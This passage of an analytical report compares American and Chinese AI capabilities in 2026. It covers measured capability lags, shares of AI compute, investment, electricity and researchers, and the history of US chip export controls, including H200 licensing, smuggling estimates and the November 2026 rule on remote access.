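A comparison made just after a Chinese release will also usually find a smaller gap than one made two months later. Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena within hours of its launch in July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It ranked third that month on Artificial Analysis's broader index. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had released stronger models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The 3% on LiveBench dates from just after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

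### Reports of a widening gap in November

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported the latest Artificial Analysis scores on 27 November: 65 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 less than three weeks earlier. The 18-point gap, 28% of the higher score, is far larger than the gap on LiveBench in October. The two gaps probably differ mostly because of the different tests and the recent American release, since China's developers can't have lost that much ground in eight weeks.

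Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method, so its November scores can't be compared with earlier ones. The November scores are good evidence of a large gap, but they can't show that it grew. The table separates measured results from three estimates: Ahmed's warning that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, the three to six months he cites from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and the Center for a New American Security's range of three to twelve months.

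| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months | Measurement |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months | Measurement |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 months | Measurement |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months | Measurement |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | 3% | Measurement |
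| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 18 points (28%) | Measurement |
| Center for a New American Security | 2026 | Chinese models in general | 3–12 months | Estimate |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Chinese models in general | Up to 9 months | Estimate |

No measurement of the lag in months is later than October, and the two most recent cover only cyber capabilities, so it is uncertain whether the overall lag has grown since the summer.

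Zilan Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently found Chinese models behind, while commentators kept describing China as catching up. She thinks this perception makes Americans reluctant to slow down. A steady lag can easily give the impression that China is catching up. If Chinese developers stay six months behind, each new model will match one that was at the frontier six months earlier, and its release will look like a narrowing of the gap.

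## Where the chips, money, electricity and researchers are

Chinese developers stayed about four to eight months behind American ones in 2026 while using roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power and a much smaller share of the money. They can get electricity more easily. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, though many of them now work elsewhere.

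### Three ways to count compute

Epoch AI tracks where AI chips end up by combining customs records from around the world with estimates of the chips that countries make for themselves. It estimates that 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China made. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, gives the yearly American shares behind that average as 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

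To work out who owns AI chips, Epoch AI estimates how many each supplier delivered, mostly from the supplier's revenue, and then divides them among the buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports (*AI Chip Owners*). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time.

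Smuggled chips probably explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%. The count by owner leaves them out, because a chip that Nvidia sold to a Malaysian company is still counted as that company's even if someone later smuggles it to Shenzhen. Customs records can reveal some of this trade, since a smuggler who hides a shipment from the exporting country may still declare it on arrival. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

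The sizes also match. Just over 5% of the world's 17.1 million H100e is about 0.9 million. Adding 660,000, Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by then, gives about 9% of the world total. The match may be partly coincidence, because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million and the customs figures cover six more months.

Neither count includes the chips Chinese developers rent abroad. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that in November 2026 rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute that could train frontier models, or roughly 1.2 million H100e. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that four Chinese developers trained six leading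 models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total AI compute by counting the chips it had bought, made, smuggled and rented. A separate article estimated the total from the compute needed to train and run China's models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e, although ChinaTalk was confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude. Later in the year the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, Chinese developers could use about 12% of the world's AI compute in April and 10% in October, including rented and smuggled chips.

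A third method is to look for the machines themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China had 15%. These estimates are only as good as the search for sites, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures of this kind as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

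| Method | Period | United States | China | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records and domestic production | 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Chips rented abroad, undeclared imports |
| Ownership | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad |
| Known supercomputers | Early 2025 | 75% | 15% | Sites that researchers had not found |

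The counts in H100e also ignore differences in memory and software, because they convert chips at their rated speed. If Huawei's chips fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's do, these counts overstate China's share.

### Five American owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in chips it designed. Each of the leading American owners had more than all Chinese companies combined.

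OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialised provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Anthropic gets much of its compute from Google, one of its two main competitors at the frontier.

For some countries, counting by company headquarters and counting by location give very different results. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and compares the two counts. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through its territory. Most American compute belongs to companies headquartered in the United States and is also located there, so Washington can regulate it on either basis.

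### Exposure to Taiwan

Nearly all of these chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Chmura, an economic consultancy, reports that as of January 2026 Taiwan supplied 94% of American imports of graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.

A disruption to Taiwan's chip supply would do more damage to China's economy than to that of the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate relies on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A carmaker that imports no chips may still have to stop production if its supplier of engine controllers can't get chips from Taiwan. Economists can use the tables to trace such purchases through several stages and across borders, and *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* describes OECD data that separate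 semiconductors from the rest of the electronics industry for this purpose. According to a post on SemiWiki, a 2022 industry report estimated that losing Taiwan's chips could cut American output by 11% and Chinese output by more.

RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* argues that Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking gives China a potential advantage, because the United States would have no good response if China took control of the island. Even if a disruption hurt China more than the United States, China could still gain leverage because it could choose when the disruption happens.

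Economy-wide exposure is a poor guide to the effect on AI. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the United States would keep its large stock but lose most of its new supply. China could continue to install the chips it makes at home. The American lead in compute would probably stop growing and could shrink over several years.

More than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). China also has about 90% of the rare earths that chip manufacturing requires.

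### Money

Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The comparison understates China's AI funding because a count of private investment isn't designed to capture public money. Much of China's public money reaches companies through government guidance funds, which invest in industries the state wants to build up.

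Figures for outside investment also leave out what large companies spend from their own earnings. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American companies with the most AI compute would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That ratio, 7.5 to 1, is much closer to the ratio of compute.

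According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by the five American companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they would need to draw on savings or borrow to keep building. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter, double its previous share.

Chinese companies have also been raising more money. Caixin Global (2026) reported in May that some were running several funding rounds at once, although investors still valued Chinese model developers far below Anthropic.

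Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, even when it includes the money AI brings in indirectly through cloud services and advertising. It puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. If the 10% applied to the August figure, the six Chinese firms would earn about $10 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone.

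A developer can stay within months of the frontier with little revenue, as Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, shows. It had about $105 million in revenue in 2025 and lost $680 million, mostly because of research spending, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, which CAISI placed about six months behind the American frontier. Investors had been willing to cover the losses, and by April its shares had risen more than 570% from their initial price. A developer in that position depends far more on continued funding from investors or the state than on revenue from customers.

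### Electricity

The United States uses more electricity for data centres than any other country. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Worldwide, AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. ChinaTalk expects American data centres of all kinds to reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

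China has the world's largest electricity system. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and, as Heffernan reports, is quickly expanding the supply for data centres. Worldwide, 17.1 million H100e and 29.6 gigawatts work out at about 1.7 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, the 3.6 million H100e that IFP's figures place inside China would need about 6 gigawatts. Even if Chinese-made chips raised that to 12 gigawatts, it would be a small load for China's grid.

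Cheap, plentiful power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for chips they don't have. Qian warns against confusing such resources with useful capabilities. In the United States, where companies can buy the chips, slow grid connections are a more serious constraint.

Newer chips ease the electricity constraint. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 40% more computing per watt each year. Most of the benefit goes to companies that can buy the latest chips, so export controls also reduce China's advantage in electricity.

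### Researchers

China educates many of the leading researchers, but more AI researchers and developers live in the United States than in any other country. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. This figure doesn't show where they work, so a Tsinghua University graduate who works at OpenAI counts as Chinese even though they add to American capability.

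More AI researchers now stay in China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Fewer are also moving to the United States. Stanford HAI finds that arrivals have fallen 89% since 2017. They fell 80% in the last year alone, so the drop up to the year before was only about 45%. A single year's figure may be unreliable, but if the change lasts, it will affect the American workforce gradually, because the researchers already there don't leave when new arrivals stop.

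These counts cover people who wrote papers or are named as inventors on patents, so most of them have never worked on a frontier training run. China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. This is better evidence of strength in top research, though frontier companies increasingly keep their most valuable methods secret.

### Why the capability gap is so much smaller than the compute gap

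An advantage in compute translates only indirectly into a lead in time. IFP has made the most detailed attempt at the conversion, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* sets out its reasoning. IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, it expects that advantage alone to give a lead of about 13 months.

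Sixteen is four doublings. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each one gives

13 months / 4 ≈ 3.25 months

Doubling compute gains so little time because the field moves fast. At this rate, larger training runs and better methods together produce as much progress in a year as multiplying compute by 13.

IFP uses a lag of 6.5 months, or two doublings of compute. Chinese developers are therefore doing as well as if the Americans had four times their compute, rather than 16 times. Most of the debate is about what explains the fourfold difference between those two figures.

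IFP attributes it to distillation, which it thinks saves Chinese developers about 6.5 months. IFP's evidence is scarce and includes DeepSeek's experiments with its own R1 model. Followers can also save money without copying outputs, by adopting methods that American developers have shown to work or by waiting a few months to buy the same training data for much less. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A LessWrong post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, adds espionage and researchers who return from American companies.

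Another explanation is that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek did find ways to get more from fewer chips. ChinaTalk doubts that this accounts for much of the gap, and cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find improvements faster. American developers can run more experiments and also adopt Chinese discoveries, especially published ones.

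The relevant compute gap may also be smaller than IFP's estimate. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China, but that a single leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Much of America's compute is not used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers had less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, because companies such as Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising, recommendations and outside customers. Developers also use part of their compute to serve users, and American developers have many more users than Chinese ones.

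Without counting distillation, IFP's conversion turns a ratio of 3.5 into an American lead of about six months, nearly the whole measured lag. If distillation also saved Chinese developers six months, their models would be level with American ones, and they aren't. Parrack's ratio may be too low, IFP may overestimate the effect of distillation, or Chinese developers may lose time for some other reason, such as poorer training data. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how much compute each developer spends on research, which outsiders can only estimate.

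Dating models by their release may explain part of the puzzle. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. With a lag of 8.5 months, IFP's conversion would leave a factor of about 2.6 to explain instead of four.

Benchmarks also test how good a country's best model is, not how many copies the country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year and that the United States would keep its lead in total computing capacity. The first prediction was wrong, but the distinction between model quality and computing capacity is still useful. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could use about nine times as many of them in its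 economy and armed forces.

Recent restrictions may show how much Chinese developers depend on American models and chips. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and in November the US government extended its export rules to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If Chinese developers depend heavily on either American models or chips, their lag behind American developers should grow as they release models trained under these restrictions. The two changes came within months of each other, so it will be hard to tell which one caused any increase.

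## American export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, writes the rules and decides on licences. It has tightened or loosened the rules every year since 2022. In January 2026 it made it possible to sell China Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for sale there. In November it made renting better chips abroad much harder for Chinese companies.

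### What needs a licence

The controls cover AI chips above a performance threshold, the servers that contain them, high-bandwidth memory, and machines for making advanced chips. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, and anyone sending them American technology needs a licence. It added Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, in 2019.

Some of these goods never pass through the United States. If a factory abroad relies on American technology to make a chip, BIS can treat the chip as subject to American law. This lets Washington stop TSMC, in Taiwan, from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies.

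The buyer's headquarters matter as well as its location. The rules apply to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid them by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Beijing criticised Washington for guidance on such subsidiaries in mid-2026, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

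Exports that require a licence can still go ahead if BIS grants one. For some exports, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means it will refuse unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. For others, it decides case by case. Much of the dispute since 2025 has been about which chips belong in which group.

### How to classify a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which depends on a chip's advertised speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the calculation, which as a formula is

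TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations (trillions a second) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because this counts as two operations. Nvidia's advertised speeds already count it that way, so an Nvidia chip's TPP is its advertised speed times the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number it processes. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length cancels this out, so a chip doesn't get a higher rating just for using less precise numbers.

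Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to comply with the rules of October 2023. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the H200 performs 1,979 trillion:

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's. Under the 2023 rules, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs an export licence, and the H200 is far above that threshold.

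Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 can also need a licence if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres, is high enough. Otherwise a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones. The density threshold is 3.2 for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, and 1.6 for chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9. It was therefore exempt from the 2023 controls, but would have needed a licence if its TPP had been 32 points higher.

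TPP leaves out memory, which is important for inference because a chip has to read a model's weights repeatedly while generating an answer. Nvidia gave the H20 fast memory, so it was better at inference than its TPP suggests. BIS now also considers memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory.

### From the first rule to the diffusion rule

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020 (McGuire, 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives its total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, just above the rule's threshold of 4,800. The rule also set a threshold for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same processing power as the A100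 and H100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced link speed with performance density as the second test. BIS also added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. Any factory that makes chips for them needs a licence to deliver them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

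In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and tightened the controls on chipmaking machines. The Dutch and American governments had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. These measures slow China's production of its own chips, whereas the earlier thresholds mainly limited what it could import.

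The United States issued two more rules in January 2025, one of which dealt with chip factories. McGuire reports that TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million AI processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025), a factory must presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless it can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved the chip's designer. BIS (2026) later postponed a deadline in this rule that had been set for April 2026.

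The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and would have controlled the weights of some advanced models. A customer could have received chips with up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

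In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also suspended a rule extending the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The suspension was to last until 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, which stopped sales. It lifted the restriction in July. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume.

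In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided the exporter meets the other conditions. The TPP limit is just high enough for AMD's MI325X and well below the ratings of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 and B300.

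| Chip | TPP | Review of exports to China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | Presumption of denial |

The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes new chips designed only for China.

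Each shipment must have a sample tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States before going to China, and they incur a 25% tariff on entry. Shipping them directly from Taiwan to China would avoid the tariff, but the presumption of denial still applies to exports from abroad.

Under these terms, a Chinese company could get permission to buy the H200, which contains a type of high-bandwidth memory that BIS bans from export to China as a separate product. The company still could not get permission to buy that memory for use in Chinese chips.

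### What Nvidia shipped

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the ban, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Since an H20 has about 15% of an H100's rated speed, that is roughly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each.

H200 sales started slowly. In July 2026, six months after the new rule, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026). Their American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which would stay outside the mainland,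 according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by then, but Beijing was holding back most of the imports. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so these chips equal about 600,000 H100e, or about a sixth of the AI compute that IFP estimates is in China.

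That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. If an H200 costs at least as much as an H20 did, those sales would cover at most 200,000 chips. Kessler's testimony rules out large shipments before July. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the reported number is too high.

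On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the H200 to China. She also told CNBC that Nvidia no longer shipped the chip to any country, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. The halt may therefore be related to the chip's age as well as Beijing's restrictions.

Chinese companies have turned to chips that comply with the export rules and need no licence. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that by October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200, for over $35 billion. That is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the August–October quarter, though the ordered cards may not all be delivered.

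### Smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents is roughly a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. If the true figure were 1.6 million, the top of Epoch's 90% range, smuggled chips would make up more than half.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips both as they left legitimate supply chains and as they reached buyers in China. For the first estimate, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It assumed that investigators had detected around a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%. Epoch's median is 530,000, rather than the 1.1 million that multiplying by four would give, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China.

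For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Selling these chips inside China is legal, so many dealers advertise, and in 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online. This approach gives a median of 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but their ranges are so wide that some agreement was likely.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the documented total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment states that $510 million worth of servers reached China and implies that the real figure was higher.

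The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's model allows that none did. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed.

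Customs records provide separate evidence, with a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100e, that sum would buy some 180,000 H100e, or more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. The two kinds of evidence may partly describe the same chips, so adding them together could count some chips twice.

Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, 32% more than in all of 2024, according to Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* (2025). Many of these went into real data centres, but Fortune (2025) reported in March that the US government was worried enough to ask Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips.

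Malaysia introduced permits for exporting such chips later that year. China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. The drop shows that enforcement can close a route, but it is unclear how much smuggling fell overall, since dealers may have switched to other countries, and The Next Web (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers were still seizing chips in June 2026.

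### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally use chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The October 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to a third country "for" a Chinese company, but BIS did not say whether a data centre that rented chips to Chinese customers was buying them for those customers. Its general advice on cloud computing was that selling computing capacity is a service that the export rules do not cover, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

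Companies built data centres across Southeast Asia to meet the demand. 80,000 Hours reports that most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore, but Tencent also rents from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. ChinaTalk's November 2026 estimate of 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents is nearly twice Epoch's median estimate for chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

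In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models there and take them home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by Fortune (2025). 80,000 Hours reports that four engineers each carried 15 drives in a suitcase because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers.

### The rule of November 2026

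*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. The threshold applies to all such customers combined, and linked data centres count as one. BIS decides on applications case by case.

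Twelve million TPP is equal to about 758 H200s. Suppose a Chinese developer rents that many for 100 days and gets 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, the same share that Epoch AI assumes for Llama 2-70B:

758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about an eighth of the compute that went into GPT-4 and less than 1% of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A developer that stays under the limit can run experiments and serve customers, but can't train a frontier model from scratch. It could rent smaller amounts of compute from many data centres, but linking them for a single training run would exceed the limit.

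Exporters must find out who uses the data centres they supply. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its clients, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future supplies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

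BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Exports to the United Arab Emirates have a separate licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS narrowed the ways chip factories can show that a customer's chip needs no licence. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the government stopped supporting it.

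The new limit does not cover two kinds of rental. Chinese companies can still rent chips in American data centres, because those chips have never been exported. BIS also exempted rentals for systems that recommend videos and products, which ByteDance and Alibaba run on a large scale. This exemption makes enforcement harder, because an operator has to know whether a customer is using its chips to rank videos or to train a language model.

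BIS claims that much of this trade was already illegal because the 2023 ban on exporting chips "for" Chinese companies always covered data centres that mainly served them. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services, which it would probably not have needed if it already had that power. Operators that relied on the old advice now face some legal risk. Earlier in November, Nvidia had asked data centres to earn at least 51% of their cloud revenue from non-Chinese customers, which would probably make them compliant under BIS's interpretation.

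The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over the rule. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

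### Do the controls explain the Chinese lag?

McGuire argues that the controls do much to preserve the American lead in AI. In his view, China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, so the lead rests on computing power alone. The controls keep Chinese chip designers from using TSMC and Chinese factories from buying the best chipmaking machines. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its greatest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper.

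He expected the H200 decision to undo part of this. If Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or later. IFP's figures suggest a modest effect on the lag. Adding three million H100e to China's 4.6 million would be 0.7 of a doubling, which at 3.25 months per doubling would shorten the lag by a little over two months. The effect could be larger if Chinese companies used most of the new chips for training, as McGuire expects.

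Prices in China show that good chips are scarce. By late October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000, three times as much as a year earlier. American policy towards the H200 had become more lenient during that year, so the increase must have come from growing demand, Beijing's import restrictions or tougher action against smugglers. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of the American licensing rules.

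There is also no useful comparison from before the controls. Epoch AI's series on the gap between American and Chinese models starts in 2023, after the first rule. Even a longer series would be hard to interpret, because the controls have never worked as written. Chinese models now trail American ones by roughly half a year, but their developers had the help of smuggled and rented American chips. This small lag is therefore poor evidence that chips don't matter, and it can't show what a fully enforced ban would achieve.

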